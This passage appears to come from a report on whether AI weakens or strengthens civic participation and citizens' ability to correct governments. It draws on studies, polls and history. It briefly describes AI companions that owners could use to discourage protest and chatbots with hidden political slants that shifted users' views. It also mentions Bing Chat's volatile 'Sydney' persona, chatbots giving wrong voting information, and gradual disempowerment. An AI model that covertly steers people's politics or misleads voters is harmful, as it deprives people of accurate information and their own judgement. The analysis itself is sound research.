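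Unlike a television, a chatbot can answer questions that people once had reason to ask their neighbours. A tenant with damp walls who asks a chatbot may get better advice and a well-written letter to her landlord, but she may not find out that six other flats are damp too. Many British postmasters whose Horizon accounting software showed false shortfalls spent years not knowing that others had the same problem.

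AI companions may also be more persuasive than older media. Political advertising changes few votes, partly because it comes from strangers. People are more inclined to adopt the views of someone they trust and want to please. Keeping up a friendship to influence someone used to take a lot of work, but software can now do it with thousands of people at once. Whoever owns the companion, or buys the company later, could use it to discourage people from joining a protest or supporting a candidate. Nobody yet knows how well this would work, and realistic experiments would be hard to run ethically.

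On the other hand, AI can take over the chores that stop people from volunteering as club officers, such as writing minutes and keeping accounts. A chatbot could also suggest that the tenant knock on a few doors. The effect depends on what people do with the time they save, and on whether the companies that make chatbots want users to spend it away from the chatbot.

### Agents instead of advocates

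An AI agent could dispute a bill, comment on a planning application or challenge a benefits decision for its user. People already delegate this kind of work to lawyers and campaign groups, as Americans did when staff-run organisations multiplied in the 1970s. Those organisations mostly represented people who could pay, but cheap AI agents could give almost everyone an advocate. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that if everyone had an AI representing their political interests, this could solve many of the problems of overseeing government. Kulveit and colleagues also list such delegates as a possible remedy.

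An AI agent may win its user's case but leave in place the rule that caused the problem, as tribunal rulings against Robodebt did. If agents get quick refunds for the people who complain most, officials will hear less from the people most likely to start a campaign. Hirschman had a similar worry about demanding parents leaving a bad school.

Agents could also find patterns that individuals miss. If they could compare cases without exposing private details, they might discover within a day that 400 people had received the same miscalculated bill, then ask each of them whether to join a lawsuit. Britain's postmasters, by contrast, took about ten years to form an alliance. Whether agents do this will depend heavily on who controls them. An agent supplied by a large technology company may argue very well with the council but be much less useful for organising a complaint against the company.

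Some civic work loses part of its value when people delegate it. Neighbours who argue about a new road sometimes learn why others want it and change their minds. They miss that discussion if AI agents speak for them instead, even if the agents faithfully report what each neighbour wanted last week. The losing side also has little reason to accept a decision that is too complex for it to check, and a bargain among thousands of agents would be very hard to check.

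### Less practice in judging and arguing

Lodge members learned to run meetings by running them, and jurors who deliberated to a verdict were more likely to vote afterwards. People who ask AI to weigh evidence and write arguments for them get less of this practice. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* compares them to drivers who rely on satellite navigation until they can no longer find their way to work. It cites studies in which uncritical reliance on AI weakened people's problem-solving and their memory of what they had learned.

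According to the same article, calculators didn't ruin mathematical skills as people once feared they would. AI is different because it can replace the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. But the studies also suggest a fairly easy remedy, since prompts that encouraged people to reflect on an answer improved their critical thinking.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies and individuals may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, and those skills would decline before AI was good enough to take over. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, describes the danger that teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone by getting more done, even if their work reflects human values less well.

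*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends this into a spiral in which human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills to challenge it, and the arrangement becomes permanent. Each step is possible, but the spiral as a whole is speculation about a society with far more advanced AI. It also assumes that nobody will respond to the early damage by teaching people to check AI's work.

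Judgement is of limited use when nobody can see how a decision was made. Some American courts make sentencing and parole decisions with the help of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court acknowledged that the program's methods were opaque but rejected a challenge to it, according to the Stimson Center. The program's owner keeps the calculation secret, so even a defendant who argues well can't check it for mistakes.

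Somebody has to find out whether an AI is well aligned, and people who have stopped exercising their own judgement will have trouble doing that. This is a problem even though a well-aligned AI might judge better than people do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* warns that refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake in that case, and that may be right for many decisions.

### The same blind spot everywhere

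If two hundred residents get all their information from the same bulletin, together they know no more than one of them does. Similarly, if most of the country asks the same few AI models whether a budget looks odd or a water report is reassuring, many people could miss the same problems.

Suppose 1,000 towns have the same fault in their water supply. In each town, 200 residents each have an independent 1% chance of spotting it, so about 870 of the towns find it and can warn the rest. Now suppose every town relies on the same AI model, which recognises 90% of all kinds of fault. There is a 90% chance that all 1,000 towns find this one and a 10% chance that none does. On average, slightly more towns find the fault, but if the model misses it, no town can warn the others.

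If residents also keep watching, about 870 towns find the fault even when the model misses it. AI therefore does harm in this example only if people stop looking because they think the model is doing it for them. Using several models would also help, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes.

There is some evidence that models from different companies share quirks. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became volatile and called itself Sydney. Companies then trained later models on text that included news stories and social media posts about Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, behaved similarly after only a few lines of prompting. It is reasonable to infer that models trained on similar text will also overlook some of the same problems. Officials may be using those models too, in which case the report and the independent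 check on it could contain the same error.

### Voices that may not be real

When some Grenfell Tower residents complained, the building's managers dismissed them as troublemakers. Officials may soon be able to dismiss a complaint by doubting that the resident who sent it exists. If an office receives 100 letters from real residents and 900 fake ones written by AI, and can't tell them apart, only about one in ten of its investigations will help a real person.

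Even honest use of AI makes letters less informative. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, the effort behind a complaint is one reason to believe it. A three-page letter used to show that somebody cared enough to spend an evening on it, but now it may have taken a minute. AI greatly helps a resident who writes poor English, but her letter may then look just like one faked with AI.

Early predictions that AI-generated content would bring down democracies have mostly not come true, and other threats have mattered more. Officials can still check a complaint by visiting the address, meeting the person or testing the water, but checks take time and some exclude people. A rule that every complaint must come with identification would silence people who are in the country illegally, as some of Bell's residents were. Physical evidence such as a water sample avoids much of this problem, because a laboratory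 can test it without knowing who collected it.

### Governments that need people less

European parties needed members less once they had public money and professional campaigners. AI could similarly make governments need their citizens less. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending. If a tenth of the population stops working and spending in protest, it loses 8% of its revenue, which is a crisis. It would lose only 2% if people's work and spending provided 20% of revenue and taxes on AI companies provided the rest.

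Governments also need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. AI systems would follow most instructions without complaint unless their makers designed them to refuse unlawful ones. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help a government predict unrest and shut it down before a protest had any effect.

Human staff are not always a reliable safeguard. In one Florida programme, software flagged people as likely to commit crimes, and officers visited them repeatedly and fined them for things like overgrown grass. According to the Stimson Center, a former officer said the aim was to make their lives miserable until they moved or sued. A newspaper exposed the programme in 2020, and a lawsuit stopped it in 2024.

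*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* discusses research that describes civil society, the rule of law and organised political parties as a "protective belt" around democracy. It warns that these protections depend on who holds the underlying power. That may be too pessimistic for countries where elections work. Politicians court pensioners, who no longer work, because they vote. The oil evidence also suggests that established democracies can cope with a government that gets money from sources other than taxes. But no democracy has yet had a government that could replace its taxpayers, soldiers and clerks all at once.

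### How much of this is happening?

The early steps of all six changes are already visible, but most of the serious harm is still speculation.

| Change | Observed | Inferred | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time with others | Some people treat AI as a friend | This takes time from neighbours and groups | Too few people know one another to organise |
| Agents instead of advocates | Companies offer agents that act for users | Agents settle cases singly and leave bad rules in place | Agents handle most of people's dealings with the state |
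| Less practice | Uncritical use weakens problem-solving in studies | People argue less well with officials | People can no longer challenge AI's decisions |
| Shared blind spots | Models from different companies share some quirks | They miss some of the same faults | A serious fault goes unnoticed everywhere |
| Doubtful voices | AI can write convincing letters | Officials trust letters less | Officials ignore written complaints |
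| Less need for people | Governments automate some decisions | Fewer staff are in a position to object | Governments can safely ignore the public |

### Fewer people could watch more

The best reason for optimism is that AI makes watching officials much less work. Suppose a council publishes 1,000 pages a month and a resident can read 40 pages an hour. Reading everything takes 25 hours, so hardly anyone does it. If a program picks out the 40 pages most worth checking, reading them takes one hour. A single volunteer could then follow a council that once took a newspaper reporter to cover, or compare the salaries of every city manager in California and notice a salary like the one in Bell.

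AI can also explain a benefits rule in plain language, translate it, and help someone write an appeal, all of which could have helped the Dutch parents. Governments can use technology to invite scrutiny too. The Stimson Center points to Taiwan, where people debate policy on the online platform vTaiwan and government agencies respond, and to Estonia, where people can see nearly all government documents and use them to contest decisions. The Center doubts that either model would transfer easily to a country as large and divided as the United States.

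How much this helps depends on the other three steps of self-correction, because the chances of completing each step multiply. The figures below are invented, except for 39%, which is the earlier estimate for 50 attentive residents.

| Situation | Notice | Report | Organise | Compel | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 residents without AI | 39% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| AI makes noticing certain | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 13% |
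| AI also helps people report and organise | 100% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 32% |
| The same, but officials can ignore the public | 100% | 80% | 80% | 5% | 3% |

With the same help from AI, people in this example would be worse off than before only if their chance of compelling officials to make a change fell below about 8%, which would be a severe loss of power.

AI also can't help people check records it has no access to, such as a contract that officials have hidden or fault records like Horizon's that a company keeps to itself. Institutions will have AI too, and they could use it to answer every complaint with ten pages of plausible reasons, or to write rules too complicated for people to understand without AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that laws could become this complicated. If that happened, people would lose some of the time that AI saves them on reading, and they would depend even more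 on the models they used.

### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that slow problems give people time to see what is going wrong and to fix it with the help of better AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further and criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Nearly all the feedback loops they describe make matters worse, whereas history has many examples of reactions that slowed a technology down or changed its course.

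English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk from AI are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did. People who feel a machine is limiting their freedom may also turn against it, even if others grow attached to it. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect the technology before it arrives.

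AI will probably also affect people's influence differently from country to country. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's government keeps tight control over both AI and public debate. These differences make it less likely that everyone will lose influence in the same way at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that countries that limit AI may fall behind economically, which would leave the countries where people have the least say as the most powerful.

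Jedlička argues persuasively that people will resist, but less persuasively that resistance will work. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power, and that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. A successful movement also needs people who know one another, can judge evidence and can put pressure on officials, and AI might weaken all three.

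Most plans for governing AI assume that the public's ability to notice and correct problems is already in good condition. Regulators expect the public to report harm, and legislators expect voters to punish them for ignoring it. Kulveit and colleagues similarly assume that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. These assumptions may be too generous. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002, and concluded that when a majority disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, it generally lost. The share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, according to an international survey of adult skills.

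Neither finding is a direct measure of people's ability to correct institutions. Gilens and Page's interpretation is open to debate, and people with poor literacy can still taste bad water and vote. But if that ability was already weak before AI, a smaller effect from AI could do serious damage, and people would have less time to respond than the word "gradual" suggests.

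## Is AI already reducing civic participation, or expanding it?

Nobody has yet shown that AI has raised or lowered civic participation overall, and the six ways it could weaken self-correction are still mostly predictions. There is no obvious damage to voting, since midterm turnout was slightly higher in 2026 than in November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out. But anger about politics could easily have hidden a small effect of AI, and turnout is a poor measure of participation in committees and public meetings.

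### Two weeks without AI

The best direct evidence is about social contact. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, randomly assigning 306 to stop for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants were still sending messages to ChatGPT.

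Few of these people used AI as a friend. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore tests whether ordinary, practical use of AI affects people's social lives.

The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differed from one another at the start.

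| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the experiment | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | Yes |
| How often they met people in person | +0.18 | Yes |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | Not quite |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | Not on average, though the gap grew over the two weeks |
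| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

These effects are small. A fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. Mood and general well-being didn't clearly change.

About 42% of the two-week group said their social lives had improved, and about as many reported little or no change. Nearly 8% said they had turned to other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues.

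Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The one-day group was meant to reduce this problem, since everyone had agreed to give up AI for a while. In the two-week group, 86% finished the experiment, compared with 74% of the one-day group, probably because the longer break paid much more. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for this difference.

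How much people used ChatGPT each day made no difference to how much they benefited from stopping. This doesn't fit the simplest explanation, that AI just took up time people would have spent together, because the heaviest users should then have benefited most. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer did benefit more, perhaps because they had built it into more of their routines.

The experiment didn't measure civic acts such as attending a meeting, volunteering or making a complaint. Social contact and civic participation can change separately. When broadband arrived in Britain, people kept seeing their friends but took less part in political parties and voluntary groups. Whom people turn to also matters. A tenant who asks her sister rather than a chatbot about damp walls may feel less lonely, but she won't know that six other flats have the same problem.

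### Fewer people follow the news

People can't correct a mistake they never hear about, and interest in the news has fallen sharply. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which covers 48 countries and territories, classes 25% of people as casual or passive news users, up from 16% in 2021. These users typically look at news about once a week and have little or no interest in it. The share of people who were very or extremely interested in news fell from 59% to about 46% over the same period.

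AI probably isn't the main cause. Only 10% of people get news from a chatbot in a given week, and 38% of them belong to the most engaged group of news users, compared with 22% of everyone surveyed. The share of people who sometimes or often avoid the news began growing before chatbots existed, rising from 29% in 2017 to 42% now, and it didn't grow in the past year. The comparison also starts during the pandemic, when people had an urgent reason to follow the news.

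AI could do more harm by taking income from newsrooms. Google search traffic to more than 2,500 websites fell by a third in the year to November 2025, according to data cited by the Reuters Institute. Many publishers blame the AI-written answers that now appear above search results, although Google mostly leaves these out of searches about serious news. If publishers cut reporters because they have fewer visitors, even people who never use AI will lose reporters who covered their council, much as newspaper readers lost local stories when television arrived.

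### Asking a chatbot about the election

Estimates of how many Americans used AI in the 2026 midterms depend on the question asked. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) puts the figure at 8% of adults in October. In the poll behind *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 21% said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Many of those who planned to use it may not have done so.

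Some people in Europe also want advice from chatbots on how to vote. Before the British local elections in May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had used a chatbot to help them decide, and one in seven were open to it, according to Tech Policy Press. One in ten Dutch people planned to get such advice for their parliamentary election in October 2025.

Chatbots still make basic mistakes about voting. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, tested them for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) and found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. ISD judged that 12% could mislead people in ways that affected their ability to vote. One model, Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong date for election day.

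As a rough estimate, if 8% of adults each asked one question about how to vote, and 12% of the answers were misleading, about 1% of adults would get a misleading answer. If they each asked five questions and the errors were independent, nearly 4% of adults would get at least one. Both figures are probably too high, because most people in Van Green's survey who asked chatbots about the elections wanted to know about candidates or issues. Friends and campaign leaflets are sometimes wrong too, so the test doesn't show that chatbot users were worse informed than other voters.

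Sending people to an official source is a good way to limit the damage. But the States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's election website in less than half of nearly 1,000 answers.

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC, 2026), 54% of Americans said it was easy to find out how to cast a ballot, down from 63% in 2024. Daily use of chatbots rose from 6% to 11% over the same two years, but the poll doesn't show a link between the two changes. Democrats' trust in information from federal agencies also fell sharply in that period, which may have affected their answers.

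A carefully designed chatbot may encourage people to vote. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Users of the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards supporters of the other party, but intentions are weak evidence because many people who mean to vote don't. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes plans to compare a guide called VoteMate with leading chatbots on accuracy and neutrality, which would help show whether ordinary chatbots could have the same benefit.

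### Do people still make up their own minds?

Voters may think harder about a ballot measure if they ask a chatbot to explain it, but they may not think about their choice at all if they ask whom to vote for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude, when asked about the Los Angeles mayoral primary, recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over city council member Nithya Raman.

*Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily such advice changes people's views. About 300 Democrats and Republicans discussed unfamiliar political topics with a chatbot, then divided a city's budget between services such as education and public safety. The researchers had secretly given some chatbots a liberal or conservative slant. After a few exchanges, people's opinions and budgets shifted toward the chatbot's slant, even when it went against their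 party. People who knew more about AI were less affected.

This shows that people can absorb a chatbot's bias without noticing, but not that they lose the ability to reason about politics. A persuasive neighbour might have moved them just as far on a subject they knew little about. To test for lost ability, researchers would have to spend months or years following people who rely on AI for political questions, then ask them to judge a new issue without it.

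A biased chatbot could still do more harm than a biased neighbour, because it could shift the views of millions of people in the same direction at once.

### Comments that people didn't write

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, rejected rules to cut emissions from gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing them. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a campaign had generated the comments through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI. When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written to it.

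Those three denials show that some of the comments were false, but not how many. A resident who agrees with a campaign and lets its software write the letter has still taken part, if only slightly, while one whose name is used without permission hasn't. An official may not be able to tell the two letters apart. Campaigns have organised form letters for decades, but officials could recognise the repeated wording and count the letters as one argument with many supporters. AI can word every letter differently, so that one campaign's letters look like thousands of separate opinions.

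The agency could have estimated how many comments were false by contacting a random sample of the people named as senders. If it reached 100 of them and 20 denied writing, the true share of false comments would probably be between 13% and 29%. But many people don't answer messages from a government agency, and those who never sent a comment may be especially likely to ignore a question about it.

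It is also hard to know whether the comments changed the decision, since board members may have opposed the rules anyway. Agencies were struggling with public comments before chatbots. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which argues for using AI in public deliberation, notes that open comment periods attract huge numbers of often repetitive messages and very little real discussion.

### Cheaper ballot initiatives

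Some countries and American states let citizens propose a law and put it to a public vote if they collect enough signatures. This is one of the few ways people can force a change without first persuading officials. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, expects AI to make these initiatives much easier and more common. One person could draft a legally sound proposal without hiring lawyers. Campaigns could then use AI to choose which doors volunteers knock on and to write a different argument for each voter.

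Altman, a political scientist who studies direct democracy, thinks initiatives can give angry people a peaceful way to change policy between elections. But he argues this works only when people debate the proposal properly. If a pensioner sees a message about pensions and an environmentalist sees one about pollution, neither sees the argument that persuaded the other, and opponents can't easily answer claims they never see. Unions and community groups need time to consult their members, so they may not be able to keep up with a campaign that writes a million messages overnight.

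The article illustrates the danger with an invented European country in 2029, where an AI-run campaign for mass deportations wins 58% of the vote. It doesn't measure whether initiatives have become more frequent or less well debated. Some of its real examples are also weak. It says the 2016 Brexit vote and Chile's 2022 plebiscite had dynamics similar to those of recent AI-driven interference, but both votes predate ChatGPT.

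Legal fees are also a poor way of filtering out bad proposals. They stop a tenants' group with a good idea and no money but barely affect a trade association that already employs lawyers. AI could therefore open initiatives to people who couldn't afford those fees. Real voters still have to sign the petition, and AI can't easily fake their signatures where officials verify them. Altman suggests a further check, a compulsory waiting period between an initiative qualifying and the vote, so that people have time to debate it.

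If Altman is right, participation statistics could be misleading. More initiatives and signatures would look like a civic revival, even if fewer people had discussed the proposals with anyone who disagreed.

### Using AI to hear more people

Governments have also used AI to run consultations that would otherwise take too much staff time. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises a review of 50 cases in 22 countries by the German foundation and the OECD. The review identifies nine uses of AI. The most common are sorting and summarising comments, answering questions and translating.

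In Cambridge, England, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse written responses to a consultation in 2024. The same year, more than 18,000 people took part in a Finnish consultation on a platform called Polis. Participants vote on short statements written by other people, and the software groups people who vote alike. This shows where the groups disagree and which statements appeal to all of them.

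The 18,000 participants in Finland were about 0.3% of the population, but far more than most serious public discussions can include. Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study an issue together before making recommendations, typically have 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez and colleagues. The Finnish figure doesn't show how many people would have joined a consultation without the software, or whether the participants were people who usually stay silent. Faster analysis in Cambridge also doesn't mean that more residents took part. A council could use the time it saves to read more comments or to employ fewer people to read them.

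AI can also help people find something they agree on. In a 2024 study, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a model called the "Habermas Machine" with small groups of people in Britain, who wrote down their opinions on a divisive question. The model drafted several statements for each group, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward those likely to win the most support. Members then criticised a statement and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

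Enríquez and colleagues want to extend this kind of help to tens of thousands of people at once. AI could prompt people to reflect before they post, summarise their arguments and keep discussions civil, at little extra cost per person. They warn that summaries tend to leave out minority views, which is a serious flaw if the minority is the group being harmed. They also don't want AI to reach conclusions for people, because people learn from having to explain themselves to someone who disagrees.

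Much of the evidence that deliberation makes people better informed and less hostile comes from forums with human facilitators. Large AI-run discussions may not have the same benefits, because voting on strangers' statements for ten minutes is very different from spending a weekend in a room with them. These tools also mainly help people report problems, and none of them requires officials to act. People who agree on a statement through software may never learn one another's names.

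### Residents against data centres

AI has increased participation most visibly by giving people something to oppose. Companies need large data centers to train and run their models, and many people don't want one nearby. They worry about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs that tracks this opposition in the United States, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and another $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In the following three months, it counted $98 billion blocked or delayed.

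Those totals are only a rough measure of what residents achieved. They add up the announced value of whole projects, so a few very large ones can dominate. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a developer who loses in one county may build in the next. Projects also fail for reasons other than local opposition, such as a lack of electricity.

Even so, the campaigns show that people can still complete all four steps of self-correction: they noticed a proposal, objected to it, organised and sometimes forced a company to withdraw. This is evidence against the claim that Americans have become too isolated or distracted to act together. But as with the Massachusetts housing meetings, the residents who turn up may not represent everyone affected, including people elsewhere who would benefit from the project.

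Data centres are unusually easy to campaign against, though, because each has a fixed location, local officials often have to approve it, and the people who would live beside it already share a town. A model that wrongly rejects one benefits claim in fifty is harder to campaign against, because the people it harms may live hundreds of miles apart and no council votes on whether it should operate. Success against data centres is therefore weak evidence that people could correct what the AI systems inside them do.

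### The study that is missing

Researchers can't yet tell whether AI changes civic participation, because no study has followed similar people with and without AI for several years and recorded whether they vote, join groups, attend meetings and complain.

It would have to be large. For a standard 80% chance of detecting an effect, each of the two groups needs roughly

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

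people, where *p* is the share who would normally do something and *d* is the change to detect. If about 49% of people normally vote, detecting a two-point change takes about 10,000 people in each group. That is around the size of the fall in midterm turnout that Gentzkow attributed to a decade of television. Even if Zhao and colleagues had checked voting records, groups of about 310 could have reliably detected only a change of about 11 points.

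Detecting changes in rarer activities takes even more people. If 10% of adults attend a public meeting in a typical year, detecting a fall to 9% would take about 14,400 people in each group. Paying 10,000 people $40 a week to avoid AI, as the deactivation experiment did, would cost nearly $21 million a year, and many would probably drop out long before the year ended.

Such a study could also miss the most important effects. Suppose a residents' association closes because AI has led half its members to stop coming. The people in the study who gave up AI lose the association too, so they look no more active than everyone else, and AI appears harmless. Comparing whole towns would avoid this, but hardly any town is without AI. The public tools are easier to test. A city that plans to introduce an AI system for complaints or consultations could start with a random half of its neighbourhoods,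 then count how many people in each half complain, attend meetings and vote, and how many problems it fixes in each.

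## What reversed past declines, and would it work under AI?

Civic participation has recovered from several past declines, usually because people built something new instead of restoring what they had lost. The remedies with the longest records are founding associations, changing election law, talking to voters in person, training members to lead, and letting residents make real decisions. Most of these raised participation, but researchers have checked much less often whether they also made officials easier to correct. That question matters more if AI leaves governments needing people less.

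### Building associations on purpose

In *The Upswing* (2020), Putnam and the writer Shaylyn Romney Garrett argue that Americans around 1900 were about as unequal, divided and isolated as they are now, and then became more equal and more involved in one another's lives over about sixty years. New associations were a large part of this. Half of the 58 largest membership organisations in the country's history were founded between 1870 and 1920. Rotary began in 1905, when Paul Harris, a lonely lawyer in Chicago, met with three acquaintances.

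Most of the largest federations started more deliberately. Skocpol, Marshall Ganz and Ziad Munson found in *A Nation of Organizers* (2000) that national founders usually planned the whole structure early, then sent out organisers to start chapters. The federal government also helped associations grow by relying on them during the First World War to raise money, save food and look after soldiers. The American Red Cross grew from about 17,000 members in 1914 to more than 20 million adults by the war's end.

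Some institutions did become easier to correct. Between 1911 and 1920, forty states began paying pensions to mothers without a husband's wage. Skocpol and three colleagues found that states tended to act sooner where women's federations endorsed the pensions early. In 1917, the NAACP, a civil rights federation founded in 1909, won a Supreme Court case against a law that kept Black families from moving onto mostly white blocks.

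But most of the other big federations excluded Black Americans, and the Ku Klux Klan, relaunched in 1915, recruited millions through the same system of dues and local chapters. Presidential turnout also fell steeply while associations multiplied, so joining and voting don't necessarily recover together. *The Upswing* is good evidence that a long decline can end, but much weaker evidence about why, because it follows one country through one period when much else was also changing.

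### Fines for not voting

Australia raised participation much faster. Turnout in its 1922 national election was below 60%. Parliament made voting compulsory in 1924, and turnout passed 91% at the next election. Most Indigenous Australians gained nothing, because they couldn't vote in national elections until 1962.

Singh (2024), a review of research on compulsory voting, explains how a fine changes a person's decision to vote. If voting costs someone $3 in bus fares and $10 in lost wages, and the fine for not voting is $20, voting leaves them $7 better off than staying at home.

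Australia's states introduced compulsory voting at different times, so researchers can compare states that had it with states that didn't yet. *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* (Fowler, 2013) found that wealthy Australians had voted far more than working-class ones before the change. Compulsory voting raised turnout in state elections by about 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of the vote by 7 to 10 points. Fowler also compared Australia with other rich countries and found that Australia began spending more on pensions after the change.

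This looks like self-correction, since people who stood to gain from pensions began to vote and the government began to spend more on pensions. The turnout estimate is strong, but the pension estimate is weaker because it depends on one country's history after 1924, and Australia may have differed from other countries in other ways.

Austria is a useful comparison because its states also introduced and dropped compulsory voting at different times. *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* (Hoffman, León and Lombardi, 2017) found that it raised turnout there by roughly 10 percentage points but changed neither government spending nor election results. The added voters tended to have no party allegiance, little interest in politics and little information about it. Compulsory voting probably changes policy when nonvoters want the same thing and a party is ready to offer it, as Labor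 was in Australia.

Compulsory voting doesn't seem to make people better at keeping watch on government. In one experiment that Singh describes, people in San Francisco who would lose a $25 gift card if they didn't vote became better informed about politics, but a similar experiment in Quebec found no such effect. More people also spoil their ballots where voting is compulsory. Research in Peru suggests that most of those who voted because of a bigger fine for not voting cast an invalid ballot.

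### Moving election day

Cities can also raise turnout without fining anyone, by holding their elections on the same day as state or national ones. California passed a law in 2015 to push cities with low turnout to do this. *What Date Works Best for You?*, a study of California election returns, finds that sharing a date with a presidential election raises local turnout by nearly 30 percentage points, a midterm by about 20 and a primary by about 8. Common Cause's *Consolidation of Elections Creates Massive Gains in Local Voter Turnout* reports that turnout tripled on average in cities that moved. Common Cause lobbied for the law, but its figure is plausible, since a 30-point gain would triple turnout in a city that started at 15%.

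Voters also become more representative of local residents. UC San Diego's *How to double voter turnout and increase representation during local elections* describes gains in representation by race, age and income in California, and slightly smaller gains in Florida.

The effect of the new dates on what city governments do is less clear. De Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw found that the dates barely change city budgets and have negligible effects on which party wins. Housing may be an exception. Ornstein (2019), in *Election Timing and the Politics of Urban Growth*, found that homeowners make up a larger share of voters in separate city elections. California cities that hold such elections issue fewer permits for new homes, and ballot measures to allow new housing fail more often on those dates. A study of city budgets could miss this, because a council can refuse a block of flats without spending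 money.

Cities that keep separate elections may differ from others in other ways, so the permit figures are weaker evidence than the turnout figures. But they are consistent with what happened at planning meetings in Massachusetts, where homeowners spoke more often than other voters and mostly opposed new housing. Changing the election date seems to matter mainly on issues where the people who hadn't been voting disagree with those who had.

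### A knock on the door

According to Dædalus' *How Do We Renovate American Democracy at the 250th?* (2026), the political scientist Lisa García Bedolla argues that reforms to voting won't bring in many of the people now left out unless someone also invites them to take part. Researchers can test the effect of invitations unusually well because they can choose at random who gets one.

In *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, Gerber and Green (2000) tested these three methods on about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, before the November 1998 election. Visits in person raised turnout substantially, letters raised it slightly, and phone calls made no difference. Other researchers disputed the statistics, especially those on phone calls, but EGAP's *Getting Out the Vote* concludes that most later experiments also found personal contact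 particularly effective.

Canvassers can't persuade people who don't open the door, so researchers report two figures, related by

effect on people reached = effect on everyone on the list ÷ share reached.

Canvassing in six local elections raised turnout by 2.1 percentage points among everyone on the list and by 7.1 points among people the canvassers could reach, which implies that they reached about 30% of the list. These results come from a follow-up study described by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials.

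Mann and Haenschen's *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* reanalysed 240 American experiments, separating national elections, when many campaigns compete for attention, from quieter ones.

| Method | Rise in turnout, quieter elections | Rise in turnout, national elections |
|---|---|---|
| Visit, per person reached | 4.6 points | 3.1 points |
| Call from a volunteer, per person reached | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
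| Call from a paid caller, per person reached | 1.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Letter using social pressure, per person on the list | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Ordinary letter, per person on the list | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |

A letter using social pressure might remind people that whether they vote is a public record. In a national election, canvassers would have to reach about 45% of the people on their list to match the letter's effect. Mann and Haenschen warn that reaching people at home has become harder since many of these experiments took place. Volunteers do two to three times as well as paid callers, perhaps because they sound more sincere.

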